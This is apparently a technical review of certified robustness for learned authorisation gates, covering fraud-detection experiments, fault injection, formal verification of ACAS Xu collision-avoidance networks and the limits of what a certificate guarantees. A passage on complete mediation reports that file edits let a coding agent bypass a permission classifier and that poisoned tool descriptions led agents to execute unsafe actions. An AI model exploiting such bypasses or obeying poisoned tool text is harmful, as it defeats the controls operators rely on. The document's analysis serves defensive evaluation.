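| Gate | Legitimate transactions certified | Fraud allowed under perturbation |
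|---|---|---|
| CAGE-Lip | 72% | 41% |
| CAGE-RS | 40% | 4.4% |
| Uncertified gate, matched for usefulness | | 47% to 49% |

CAGE-Lip was only slightly better than the uncertified gate, even though its certificates were valid. If a perturbed fraudulent transaction receives a certified allow, the original lies within the certified neighbourhood, so the trained gate allows the original too. The trained gate must therefore allow at least 41% of the fraud even without perturbation.

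CAGE-RS also certified far fewer legitimate transactions, and any stricter rule on the same score would admit less fraud, so the 4.4% does not show that smoothing makes a gate more faithful. To compare the two methods fairly, an evaluator would have to make CAGE-Lip strict enough that it also certifies only 40%.

On 3,000 held-out transactions, 68 of them fraudulent, a certified gate automatically approved 37% and had an in-budget fraud rate of 4.4%. An uncertified gate set to approve the same share had a rate of 53.2%. This is good evidence that requiring a certificate protects against perturbations better than simply approving fewer transactions.

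These figures make sense as shares of the fraudulent transactions, although the preprint's text reads as if they were shares of the approved ones. They cannot be shares of the approvals, because 53.2% of about 1,110 approvals would be 590 fraudulent transactions, and the sample contained 68. The 4.4% is then about three transactions, so the 95% Wilson interval is wide, from 1.5% to 12%.

The gate was also weak for this dataset. In NVIDIA's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Detect Fraud*, a model from the team that won the 2019 competition on these data reached an AUC of 0.936 when trained on the first 75% of the labelled transactions and tested on the rest. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* reports AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.81 for two of its baseline models. The test sets and input fields differ, but a much better gate was clearly possible.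 The 41% therefore measures how little a certificate achieves on a poor gate, and a good certified fraud filter might do much better.

It may be difficult to build a certified gate with that accuracy. The winning model and the best ones in the 2026 comparison are boosted decision trees, whose scores jump when a field crosses a threshold. They have no Lipschitz constant, so the margin test does not apply to them, although smoothing does.

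### Fields that the policy does not read

Records often contain many fields that are irrelevant to the policy. Delattre and colleagues tested a policy that depends on five fields and added irrelevant fields to the records. They trained smoothed gates that differed in which fields they took as input.

| Fields available to the gate | Agreement with the policy, 20 fields in total | 50 fields | 100 fields |
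|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 0.933 | 0.850 | 0.742 |
| Only the five relevant fields | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.983 |

The irrelevant fields do harm because training on limited examples leaves them with small nonzero weights. Suppose a gate gives each of 95 irrelevant fields a weight of 0.02, and their values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. Together they shift the score by about 0.02 × 0.3 × √95, or 0.06, in a typical record. This shift is as large as the error in the running gate's boundary, and it changes from record to record.

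Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/120, which suggests that the test used only 120 records. The drop from 0.933 to 0.742 is still too large to be chance, but chance could explain the small differences in the second row.

Restricting the gate to the relevant fields (projection) fixes the problem, but it requires knowing which fields the policy uses. That is easy when the policy is executable, but then CAGE-Exact may be available anyway. For an unwritten policy, the result for a gate trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero is more relevant. This gate kept about 8 to 25 fields and agreed with the policy on at least 91.7% of the records at every size. Training on noisy copies helped less, with 86.7% agreement at 100 fields.

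An earlier sweep found no certified false allows with up to 50 numerical fields. With 100 fields, the certified false allow rate was 23%, although the gate still agreed with the policy on 92.1% of the records. In the padded test, the gate that read all 100 fields had a rate of 1.7%, which would be two records out of 120. The two rates are hard to compare because the 1.7% may be a share of all records instead of certified allows.

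### Stale data and other escapes

Even a faithful gate protects only against errors inside the perturbation set, so the radius of 0.10 needs separate evidence. Delattre and colleagues introduced faults into the software that assembles records and measured how far each fault moved the record, using 4,000 samples per fault.

| Fault | Share of faulty records inside the perturbation set |
|---|---|
| Wrong source, wrong policy version or outdated environment label | 100% |
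| Small variation when a value is read again | 99.8% |
| Inconsistent scaling of values | 97.4% |
| Stale cached values | about 64% |
| Values swapped between fields | 13% to 18% |
| Another entity's record returned from the cache | 0% to 1% |

Delattre and colleagues rely on checks before the gate to catch the last two faults. That seems reasonable for a swapped field, which will often contain an impossible value. Stale data are harder to catch from the values alone, because they were all correct a short time ago.

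The paper measures staleness by using an earlier transaction on the same card in place of the current one. The 95th percentile of drift exceeded 0.10 after about ten seconds. The false-allow rate measures how often the system allowed a transaction that was unsafe according to the current record.

| Maximum age of the record | Drift, 95th percentile | System's false-allow rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.174 | 1.8% |
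| 30 minutes | 0.239 | 3.4% |
| 6 hours | 0.292 | 5.8% |
| 120 days | 0.306 | 7.1% |

The certified false-allow rate was zero at every age. No certified neighbourhood contained an unsafe record, but the fresh record sometimes lay outside the neighbourhood.

The estimates for short delays are less certain. A second run with finer steps gave a system rate of 3% to 5% for scores 30 to 90 seconds old, about twice the 1.8% reported at 60 seconds. Below ten seconds, there were too few repeat transactions on the same card to measure the rate. Delattre and colleagues found no well-tested age limit under a minute that kept the rate below 1%, and they recommend recalculating the score at the moment of decision. This looks necessary, at least for card payments, because caching a score for even a minute undermines the assumption behind the certificate.

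Protection ends quickly outside the certified set. With a correct gate certified for a radius of 0.10, an adversary who could move records by 0.11 caused false allows in 4.6% of certified cases in finance and 8.3% in monitoring. When the adversary could make two category changes instead of one, the rates were 12.6% and 29.7%. A larger set would cover these cases but also send more safe actions to reviewers.

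A better-shaped set can recover some of that loss. On the card payments, the 95th percentile of drift was 0.055 in one field and 0.019 in another, so a ball with the same radius in every field is too large for some of them. In an experiment with six fields, Delattre and colleagues gave each field its own radius while still covering 95% of the faults. The exact method then allowed 62% of actions, up from 45%. With either shape, about 3.8% of the allowed actions were unsafe because of the faults that the set didn't cover.

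### Where the policies and settings came from

Delattre and colleagues wrote most of the policies themselves. For card payments, they set the risk score limit at about 0.49 and made it 0.08 stricter for one source. Three rule engines, including one built to detect money laundering, gave exactly the same results as their calculation of which records were vulnerable. This match confirms that they translated the rule correctly, but not that any bank uses such a rule.

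The best outside example is the French housing rule encoded in OpenFisca, which sets income ceilings by geographical zone. The ceilings differ between zones by €5,029 to €34,543. Of 20,000 generated cases, 1,773 passed both separate checks but failed the joint one. A gate that checked only the observed record granted all of these, and CAGE-Exact granted none. This differs from the credit-check example because the zone describes the applicant, not the source of the data, but the theorem still applies as long as an application can contain both a wrong zone and a slightly wrong income.

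A search of about 1,424 public policies for cloud systems found 39 with numerical thresholds, none of which varied with the source of the data. A search of public registries of tools for agents found 31 possible cases among 622 tools with structured returns, but closer inspection found no documented threshold that varied in this way. Delattre and colleagues accept that they have not measured how common the problem is, and claim only to show that it exists and how it works. The searches do not show that the problem is rare either, because public code is a poor guide to the private rules of banks.

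The results for CAGE-Lip also depend on how much the program scales up a record's numerical fields before the network processes them. The margin test uses a correspondingly larger constant. If the scaling factor is too small, the network cannot resolve the numerical fields and misplaces the boundary. In one run on synthetic data, a factor of 2 produced a certified false-allow rate of 10%. For some experiments, Delattre and colleagues chose the largest factor that kept the measured rate at zero, so the zero is uninformative by itself. With a factor of 3, coverage in finance was 59%, so scaling probably explains why CAGE-Lip covered about 65% in one test and a third in another.

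They partly answered this objection by choosing the factor on half of the records and testing it on the other half. The certified false-allow rate stayed at zero in all three runs on both datasets, with coverage of 78% on the policy engine's finance labels and 97% on synthetic data. This is good evidence that the result did not come from fitting the factor to the test records. The method still does not help an operator with an unwritten policy, who cannot calculate the certified false-allow rate and so cannot use it to choose the factor.

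Coverage figures can also make the learned gates look more useful than they are, because the figures exclude all the records that a sound gate must refuse. On natural traffic, CAGE-Exact decided 57% of the card payments and 46% of the readings in a server dataset without human review. In the other cases Delattre and colleagues measured, the learned gates at strict settings decided only 2% to 14%, leaving at least 86% to reviewers.

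No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments. Delattre and colleagues have promised to release their code. Other groups could check the CAGE-Exact results by running the same policies on any rule engine. The learned gates need more scrutiny, since the measured error rate rose from zero to 8.2% when the data and the policy changed.

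## Proving that a gate agrees with its specification

A measured error rate applies only to the policy and the mix of records used to measure it. A proof that a gate agrees with its specification covers every record in a stated domain, so it still holds when the mix of records in that domain changes. Such proofs are possible for simple rules and small networks, and the simplest proof needs no learned gate.

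### Rules made of linear thresholds

For a rule that allows a record x when w·x ≤ b, the exact test given earlier for an ℓ2 distance of ε is w·x + ε‖w‖ ≤ b. To prove it, take any change δ of length at most ε. Then

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ ≤ w·x + ‖w‖‖δ‖ ≤ w·x + ε‖w‖

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the test passes, no change within ε can break the rule. If it fails, the change δ = εw/‖w‖ has length ε and raises the left side by exactly ε‖w‖, so x + δ is a nearby record that the rule forbids.

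For example, let x₁ be a risk score and x₂ a scaled amount, and let the rule be 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 3. Since ‖w‖ = 5, the left side can rise by up to 0.50 when ε = 0.10. The record (0.40, 0.30) gives 2.4, which can rise to 2.9, so it passes. The record (0.50, 0.30) gives 2.7, which can rise to 3.2 at the neighbour (0.56, 0.38). That neighbour breaks the rule, so the record fails.

Testing each threshold separately is exact when a rule requires all of them to hold, but not when they are joined by "or". Suppose a rule allows a record when x₁ ≤ 0.50 or x₂ ≤ 0.50. At (0.42, 0.42), each threshold fails its own test because either field could increase by 0.10 to 0.52. But a record is forbidden only if both fields exceed 0.50, and the nearest such records are about 0.113 away. Separate tests would refuse this record even though its whole neighbourhood is safe, so they are sound but incomplete.

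### Reasons to train a gate anyway

Memory is the best-documented reason to replace an executable rule. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the tables of one aircraft collision-avoidance system need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Speed can be another reason. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, ran the same kind of system on a desktop computer, where a decision took 123 microseconds on average with the table and 1.6 microseconds with a neural network.

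A rule may also be known only through labeled examples. A learned gate is most useful in that case, but no one can prove that it agrees with the rule, because the rule has not been fully stated.

### Checking a grid

If the gate's score cannot change too quickly, a finite number of checks can cover infinitely many inputs. As before, let h be the gate's score and m(x) the distance from x to the nearest unsafe input. Suppose h has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The distance m does too, because moving x changes its distance to a fixed set by at most the distance moved.

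An evaluator chooses a grid such that every possible input lies within r of a grid point, and finds that h ≤ m + η at every grid point. For any input x, let g be a grid point within r. Then

h(x) ≤ h(g) + r ≤ m(g) + η + r ≤ m(x) + η + 2r

The gate therefore overestimates the margin by at most η + 2r at any point. Exchanging h and m in the argument gives the same bound on underestimates, so if the two agree within η on the grid, they agree within η + 2r everywhere. If the operator allows x only when h(x) > ε + η + 2r, then every point in an allowed input's perturbation set is safe under the specification.

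In the running example, a grid of 100 points at 0.005, 0.015 and so on has r = 0.005. The largest overestimate on the grid is 0.06, so the bound is 0.07. The gate then certifies scores below 0.49, compared with 0.50 when the exact overestimate is known.

Checking only unsafe inputs can give a tighter bound. If every unsafe input has an unsafe grid point within r, then h on unsafe inputs can exceed its highest score on those grid points by at most r. That highest score is 0.055, at the lowest unsafe grid point, 0.605. Adding r gives 0.06, the exact value.

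The first version of the argument requires comparing margins, not just verdicts. Under the earlier policy that also forbids scores from 0.300 to 0.301, the gate 0.60 − x wrongly allows scores in that strip. No grid point falls in the strip, so comparing verdicts does not detect the error. Comparing margins does, because at 0.295 the true margin is 0.005 and the gate's score is 0.305. For rules whose linear thresholds must all hold, the margin of an allowed record is the smallest value of (b − w·x)/‖w‖, but human labels do not provide such a distance.

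The number of checks rises steeply with the number of fields. If each field runs from 0 to 1, a spacing of 0.01 requires 100 points per field, which makes 10,000 points for two fields and 10²⁰ for ten. At a billion checks per second, ten fields would take about 3,000 years. The result would also be weaker, because r, which is half the diagonal of a grid cell, grows from 0.007 with two fields to 0.016 with ten.

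Rounding the inputs avoids the need for a Lipschitz bound. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes systems that round each input to a grid point before running the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and an evaluator can test it on all of them, whatever the network's size or architecture. If rounding moves a record by at most r, the rule must permit everything within ε + r of each grid point that the gate allows. However, with only 10,000 grid points, the operator could store the correct verdicts and use that list as the gate instead of the network.

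Checking a gate's output on every possible input can prove that it agrees with its specification. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) uses this method to compare a tiny binary network with a second model of the same function. The network has two inputs, so four runs cover the whole domain.

### Searching the unsafe inputs with a verifier

A complete verifier can avoid the grid when the gate is a small ReLU network and the rule consists of linear thresholds. For each threshold, the verifier finds the highest score the gate gives to any input that violates that threshold. Let η be the largest of these scores. If the operator changes the gate to allow x only when h(x) > η, the gate allows nothing the policy forbids. Any certificate for an input that the corrected gate allows then also holds for the policy.

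In the running example, η is 0.06, and the corrected gate allows scores below 0.60. The correction has little downside here because the gate's error is the same at every score.

This search's running time depends mainly on the network's units. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verifying a network is NP-hard even with one input and one output, because a deep network can bend very many times along a single line. A Lipschitz bound makes the one-input case easy, because checking a grid of points is then enough, up to an error of 2r.

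### Aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have tried most of these methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, both speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. Engineers calculated the advisories in advance and stored them in tables, which serve as the specification. Boniol and colleagues describe five tables, each holding nearly 90 million states and taking up 944 MB.

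An early design replaced the tables with 45 neural networks, each with 300 hidden units. According to *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022), the networks together take up less than 3 MB. They choose among five advisories, while a gate chooses between allow and refuse, but fidelity means the same thing for both.

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it required a turn. Most states require no turn, so an overall average would hide the errors that matter most. Some of the disagreement may be because the networks were prototypes trained on an early version of the tables.

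#### Proofs of chosen properties

In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a complete verifier, and used it to prove ten chosen properties on some of these networks. One property requires a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls these properties sanity checks because they do not establish that the aircraft stays safe over time.

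Proving that the networks satisfy the ten properties does not prove that the networks agree with the tables. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten properties fail on at least one of the five tables. If a network satisfies a property at a state where its table violates that property, the network and the table must disagree there. Someone then has to decide whether the table or the property is the specification.

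#### Proofs of agreement, with the table as a fallback

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treat the table as the requirement. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table states. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it matches the table's advisory at one or more corners. A fast incomplete verifier settled many boxes in about 15 minutes, and complete verifiers took another 48 to 63 hours on the rest, depending on the network's design.

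The system stores the table entries for every box that fails. During flight, it uses the table if the current input lies in a stored box and runs the network otherwise. This proves agreement between the table's states as well as at them, though agreement is defined loosely in some boxes. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory. In the others, the network may choose any advisory found at the corners.

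The proof covers 304,000 boxes, with one fixed speed for each aircraft and no vertical separation. Covering all combinations of speeds would require 121 times as many boxes and eight to ten months of computation at the same pace. Damour and colleagues chose speeds that they consider the worst case most of the time. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the proof does not extend to other speeds.

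Christensen and colleagues use a simpler check. They run the network at every table state, store each state where it is wrong, and round any input that is not a table state to the nearest one. They tested this on two simplified public systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. The table compares their sizes with that of a plain array that uses one byte for each state's advisory.

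| System | States | States the networks get right | Networks plus stored exceptions | Plain array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB | 2.1 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues report large memory savings relative to the 4 GiB of the full ACAS X tables, but these simplified systems have far fewer states. For both systems, the plain array would be smaller and just as correct. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the exceptions would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but any one of the nine advisories can be stored in half a byte, which would reduce the array to 17.4 MiB. The experiment therefore demonstrates the guarantee but not a saving in memory.

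The fallback design is still useful because its guarantee does not depend on how good the network is. A poor network only makes the list of exceptions longer. An authorisation gate could work the same way, running the policy engine wherever the learned gate has not been proved to agree with it.

Boniol and colleagues show that exact compression may not need a network. They write each state as 30 bits and build a binary decision diagram, which tests one bit at a time and stores identical branches only once. Each of the five diagrams takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with about 90 MB for a table that stores one byte per state. They checked the generated code against every table entry, and it ran faster than the networks on average. But the diagrams discard the scores behind each advisory, and ACAS Xu needs those scores when several aircraft are nearby. For a single yes-or-no decision from a finite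 table, a decision diagram is a strong alternative to a learned gate.

#### Proofs about the whole system

The table is only a means of keeping the other aircraft out of a protected envelope, which Pagetti (2023) describes as the intended function in slides on the fallback design. Proving that the other aircraft stays out requires a model of how both aircraft move after each advisory.

Julian and Kochenderfer checked whether their two simplified aircraft collision avoidance systems could allow a near collision. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If that set contains no near collision, the system is safe as long as the aircraft move as assumed. The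 method overestimates what is reachable, so finding a near collision in the set does not prove that one can happen. Checking the horizontal system took 14.8 billion verifier queries and 227 hours of processor time.

Both systems passed under the basic assumptions. The vertical networks gave the table's advisory in only 94.9% of states, so perfect agreement was not necessary for safety. The vertical proof assumes that the other aircraft flies level, and it still holds with an extra 5 ft/s² of variation in the aircraft's acceleration, but not with 6. With a three-second pilot delay, it failed until Julian and Kochenderfer restricted repeated reversals of the advisory. The horizontal proof failed when they relaxed the turn rates slightly or allowed a 5% error in position.

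Bak and Tran examined the original 45 networks by working backwards from collisions to find the encounters that could lead to them. They assumed that sensors were perfect, every advisory was obeyed immediately, and the other aircraft flew in a straight line. They found collisions and confirmed them with the original networks without rounding. This proves that the compressed system is unsafe even under favourable conditions. An evaluator would have to rerun an encounter with the tables to learn whether the compression caused that collision.

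### Comparing two networks

A rule that requires several linear thresholds to hold at once can be written as a small ReLU network, because its score is the minimum of several linear functions and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Checking whether a gate follows such a rule then means checking whether two networks agree.

*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) gives a procedure for checking whether a gate agrees with its specification when both are ReLU-type networks. It splits a convex domain into pieces until both networks are linear on each piece, and then compares their coefficients. If the coefficients match on every piece, the networks are equivalent on that domain. Otherwise, the procedure finds an input where they differ. It can also map the region where their outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance, which is more useful for a trained gate because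 training almost never reproduces a rule exactly. The procedure is guaranteed to finish, but it can take a long time because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

A proof about one network can also apply to another that only roughly agrees with it. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* bounds the difference in output between ACAS Xu networks and substitutes with two layers of ten units. If a substitute satisfies a property by more than this bound, the original does too. If the substitute's margin is too small to decide, the verifier has to check the original network.

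Standard tools are beginning to support such questions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a verification query language that, unlike the previous version, can name several networks and relate them to one another. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, every benchmark in the main track came with a version in this language, though tools still fell back to the old format for constructs they did not recognise.

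One entrant's list of the competition's benchmarks runs from the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 hidden units each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. An entrant may attempt a benchmark without solving it. Queries about image classifiers typically concern a small neighbourhood of one image, and agreement over a whole domain is much harder to prove. The queries in a benchmark may take at most six hours in total, so a benchmark with 100 queries allows less than four minutes per query on average.

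Under the 2026 rules, an input also no longer refutes another tool's proof if it breaks the property only within a numerical tolerance of 0.0001. Rounding can change the verdict on an input very close to a boundary, and it also produced the false certificates in Murray's tests.

### What blocks these proofs for text

Each of these methods starts with a rule, a table or a stated property that a computer can evaluate. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) states that any proof of correctness requires a formal specification. A written policy against harmful content is not a formal specification, so even a faster verifier would have no complete query to check.

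Checking every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts. The covering argument could reduce the number of prompts to check only if prompts that were close under some useful distance had similar margins. The number of changed words is not such a distance, as the cake and bomb prompts showed.

Developers could try to prove that a small guardrail agrees with a larger model that judges harm, but the guardrail would then share the larger model's mistakes. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses a narrower question, whether two implementations of the same model compute the same function. A proof of equivalence could show that an optimised guardrail is still the classifier its developers tested, but not that the classifier follows the policy.

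Parts of a text policy can still be executed as code. For example, a program can check whether a message contains a listed account number, and an operator can run that check alongside the learned gate. For the rest of the policy, a human reviewer can replace the table as the fallback. But Damour and colleagues could calculate in advance where their networks needed the fallback, and nobody can do that for harmful prompts without first knowing the correct verdicts.

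## What a certified allow guarantees in deployment

A certificate is a statement about a trained gate, but an operator who acts on a certified allow relies on the stronger conclusion that the action will do no harm. Five premises connect the certificate to that conclusion. Let x be the input the gate receives, and x* the input it would have received without error or tampering.

1. The certificate is correct. The gate therefore allows every input in the perturbation set around x.
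2. The true input x* lies in that set. The gate would therefore allow x* too.
3. Within the set, the specification allows every input that the gate allows. It therefore allows x*.
4. The specification forbids everything unsafe. The action is therefore safe for x*.
5. Every action that could do harm passes through the gate, and the system carries out exactly the action that the gate checked.

Lipschitz bounds and smoothing address only whether the certificate is correct. An exact check of an executable policy also settles whether the gate agrees with the policy, because the policy itself is the gate. The remaining premises, about the data, the rule and the surrounding software, need separate evidence whatever the gate is.

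### Evidence for each premise

A certificate's guarantee depends on correct computation, and Tobler and colleagues and Murray found false certificates caused by bugs and rounding errors. In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that certification code is still mostly research software. They recommend following the example of differential privacy, a technique that protects personal data by adding noise to published statistics. Preparing it for real use led researchers to study rounding errors and side channels (leaks through traces such as running time). Good evidence that a gate's certificates are computed correctly would be a machine-checked certifier, an allowance for rounding, and a search that finds no counterexamples inside certified neighbourhoods.

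If the true input lies outside the perturbation set, even a correct certificate gives no protection. Delattre and colleagues tested this by replacing true records with invented ones. Their gate refused every invented record within 0.10 of the truth but allowed 28% of those at a distance of 0.40 and all of those furthest away.

Fault injection can show how large ordinary errors are. Delattre and colleagues passed faulty records through Marble, an open-source engine for detecting fraud and money laundering. They set the radius at 0.052, the 95th percentile of the errors in one half of the data, and tested it on 800 other transactions. Among the faults that the radius was meant to cover, only 0.6% both fell outside the set and changed the engine's decision. For swapped fields and records of the wrong entity, the figure was 20.7%. These results are useful evidence about accidents, but an attacker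 does not draw errors from that distribution, so the operator also needs controls that limit how far anyone can alter a record, such as signatures on the data.

A proof over the whole domain or an audit of certified allows can support the claim that the gate agrees with the specification. If the gate and specification disagree, a valid certificate may cover forbidden inputs, as it does for the running gate at an observed score of 0.55.

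Even a perfectly followed specification may permit harm. A cap of 0.60 on a risk score is useful only if transactions below the cap are rarely fraudulent, and the best evidence for that is outcome data. On 10,000 card payments with a natural mix of records, Delattre and colleagues found fraud in 2.8% of all payments, in 3.3% of those their gate held back, and in none of those it certified. These rates imply that the gate certified roughly 1,500 payments, about 40 of which would have been fraudulent at the average rate. The rule therefore tracked fraud well in these data. But outcome data arrive late and include only recorded harms.

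A specification that applies to one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. For example, a limit of €1,000 per payment allows ten payments of €900, which total €9,000. Delattre and colleagues exclude such accumulation from their guarantee. A policy could cover it with a field for the running total, but that field may also be out of date.

The last premise, which security engineers call complete mediation, fails when an agent can reach the same effect by another route. Delattre and colleagues cite a 2026 stress test by Ji and colleagues of the automatic permission mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The permission system missed 81% of the dangerous cases, partly because edits to files within a project could bypass the classifier. An operator can support this premise by listing every route to the protected resource and having the resource reject requests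 that the gate has not approved.

The agent may also propose the wrong action. The certificate from Delattre and colleagues covers errors in the record for one fixed action, so it does not protect against this. When poisoned tool descriptions made agents confuse one action with another, the residual rate of unsafe execution was 31%.

Evidence for different premises may share a weakness. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) discusses this problem for models of physical systems such as vehicles, where components may depend on the same sensors, preprocessing or training data. For an authorisation gate, the adapter that builds the record is one such shared component. If the auditor reads the record from the same faulty adapter, the audit will confirm the gate's mistake.

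### What remains when agreement is unverified

An operator with a correct certificate and good evidence about the size of input errors knows that the gate would have made the same decision on the true input, even if the operator has never compared the gate with its specification. Investigators of a bad allow can therefore rule out small errors in the record and small edits by an attacker as its cause.

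An operator cannot conclude from a certified allow that the action complied with the policy, or even that most actions with certified allows did. A gate that allows everything has a valid certificate for every decision, and the share of its allowed actions that violate the policy depends only on what people ask it to approve.

This limits what a certificate can contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Spotorno and colleagues write that a Lipschitz bound can support a particular robustness argument, but a safety case also depends on the hazards, the requirements, the development process, and the hardware and software. A safety case could cite the certificate to support the claim that small input errors don't change the gate's decisions, but it would have to list the gate's agreement with the policy as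 an open assumption.

### The price of soundness

A sound gate allows x only when every input in the perturbation set is safe, so it must refuse some actions that the policy permits. Let m(x) again be the distance from x to the nearest unsafe input. If m(x) < ε, the perturbation set contains an unsafe input, so a sound gate must refuse x even if the policy permits x.

Delattre and colleagues state this as a limit on every sound gate. The proof does not depend on the gate's accuracy or the certification method, so it applies to a perfect policy engine as much as to a neural network. In the running example, a sound gate must refuse every observed score above 0.50. If scores are spread evenly, it refuses one sixth of the actions the policy allows.

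A score of exactly 0.50 is a borderline case, but the gate may allow the action because the nearest forbidden scores lie just above 0.60, outside the perturbation set. Such ties hardly matter in practice, since Delattre and colleagues found only seven in about 886,000 evaluations of card payment records.

Operators can also use the limit as a test, because no sound gate can allow a larger share of inputs than the share with m(x) ≥ ε. The running gate certifies observed scores up to 0.56 and the limit is 0.50, so the gate is unsound. An operator could discover this by counting allows, without examining any of them. Passing the test doesn't prove that a gate is sound, since a gate can allow few inputs and still choose the wrong ones.

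Better data can reduce this loss by justifying a smaller ε, but a better network cannot. Allowing for more kinds of error increases it. When Delattre and colleagues let two categories be wrong instead of one, their Lipschitz gate's coverage of robustly safe finance records fell from 59% to 51%, and with three it fell to 45%. These percentages understate the loss because they are shares of the robustly safe records, whose number can only shrink as more categories are allowed to be wrong.

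An attacker can force abstentions by sending many inputs close to the boundary. In a simulation with the exact policy check, Delattre and colleagues used this attack to raise the abstention rate from 41% to 99% without causing any false allows. The attack therefore overloads reviewers but gets nothing unsafe approved, at least while the reviewers keep up. Limiting the number of requests from each source lowered the abstention rate to 37%. Reducing ε to 0.02 lowered it only to 75% and left some of the original errors uncovered.

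Review is also limited by the information reviewers have. A reviewer who sees the same stale record as the gate can check only whether the policy allows the record as shown. To improve on the gate's refusal, reviewers need a way to find the true values, such as rerunning the credit check.

### Does certified robustness imply security?

Cullen and colleagues argue in a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Their central point is that a wrong answer can be certified too. For example, if a classifier returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input, smoothing certifies that class at every input, with a radius of about 0.67σ.

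They also describe how an attacker may get around a valid certificate by using a kind of change that the norm handles badly, such as rotating an image. The radius may be hard to interpret, because a radius of 2 could be very large in a dataset where inputs of different classes lie within 2 of each other and very small in another. Researchers mostly report results on a few standard image datasets.

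Cullen and colleagues also argue that words such as "guaranteed" may lead a company to drop other protections, so the certificate could make the whole system less secure. They call this security theatre. They reply to the objection that any added protection is an improvement by saying that complacency may outweigh the benefit. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how certificates change behaviour. Their closest evidence is studies of how people respond to privacy guarantees.

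The best reply is that the critique identifies missing premises but does not show that operators can never supply them. When a classifier judges a photograph, nobody knows at that moment whether the label is right or how much an attacker has changed the image. With an authorisation record, however, the policy may be executable, and fault injection can measure how far records deviate. The certificate is then one checked step in an argument whose other steps can also be checked.

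Certificates can give some information about risk even when the gate is poor. In the fraud experiment, a certified gate allowed far less fraud under perturbation than an uncertified gate that approved the same number of transactions. Cullen and colleagues accept that certified radii might help rank inputs by risk, but call this a heuristic without theoretical support. That seems right, and the heuristic worked in the fraud experiment. Their conclusion holds for most published certificates on images and text, where researchers do not claim to have established the other premises.

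### From one decision to a million

Even a small error rate produces many errors when a gate makes many decisions. Delattre and colleagues report an audit that bounds the false-allow rate of a learned gate at 2.1% with 95% confidence. Over a million allows, this bound permits up to 21,000 false ones, though the true number may be far lower.

Smoothing's sampling error also adds up. With an error probability of 0.001 per decision, a million decisions could produce up to 1,000 invalid certificates on average. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so an operator can control the total by dividing it up. For a total of 0.01 over a million decisions with eight checks each, every check gets

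α = 0.01 / 8,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁹

With σ = ε = 0.10 and τ = 0.90, the lower bound on p(x) must reach 0.9887. If the base gate allows all n noisy copies, the bound is α^(1/n), so n must be at least about 1,810. The earlier setting, which controlled the error for each decision separately, needed 794 copies. Covering a million decisions only about doubles the minimum because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

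Delattre and colleagues nevertheless found that their smoothed gate stopped allowing anything once they corrected for a long deployment. The number of samples may explain much of this. With their usual 2,000 noisy copies per check, a single refusal fails the check at this α. With 10,000 copies, a check can still pass with up to about 55 refusals. The running gate then has an even chance of passing at a score of about 0.406, compared with 0.417 when the correction covers only one decision. The correction therefore makes the gate only slightly stricter if the operator can run that many samples.

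An operator who doesn't know how long the deployment will last can give each decision a smaller share than the one before. If decision number t receives 0.01 × 6/(π²t²), the shares never add up to more than 0.01. At the millionth decision, each of the eight checks needs about 3,070 samples.

A valid Lipschitz certificate does not weaken as the classifier makes more decisions, because its bound on the Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs at once.

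Fidelity errors accumulate with both methods. If one certified allow in 10,000 is false, 10,000 certified allows have a 63% chance of including at least one false allow. For a 99% chance of none in a million, the false-allow rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 300 million audited allows without an error to support that claim, so most operators could support it only with a proof that the classifier agrees with the specification.

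These calculations also assume that inputs arrive at random. An attacker who finds one false allow can submit the same input again, or many inputs like it. The expected number of false allows then depends on how often the attacker tries.

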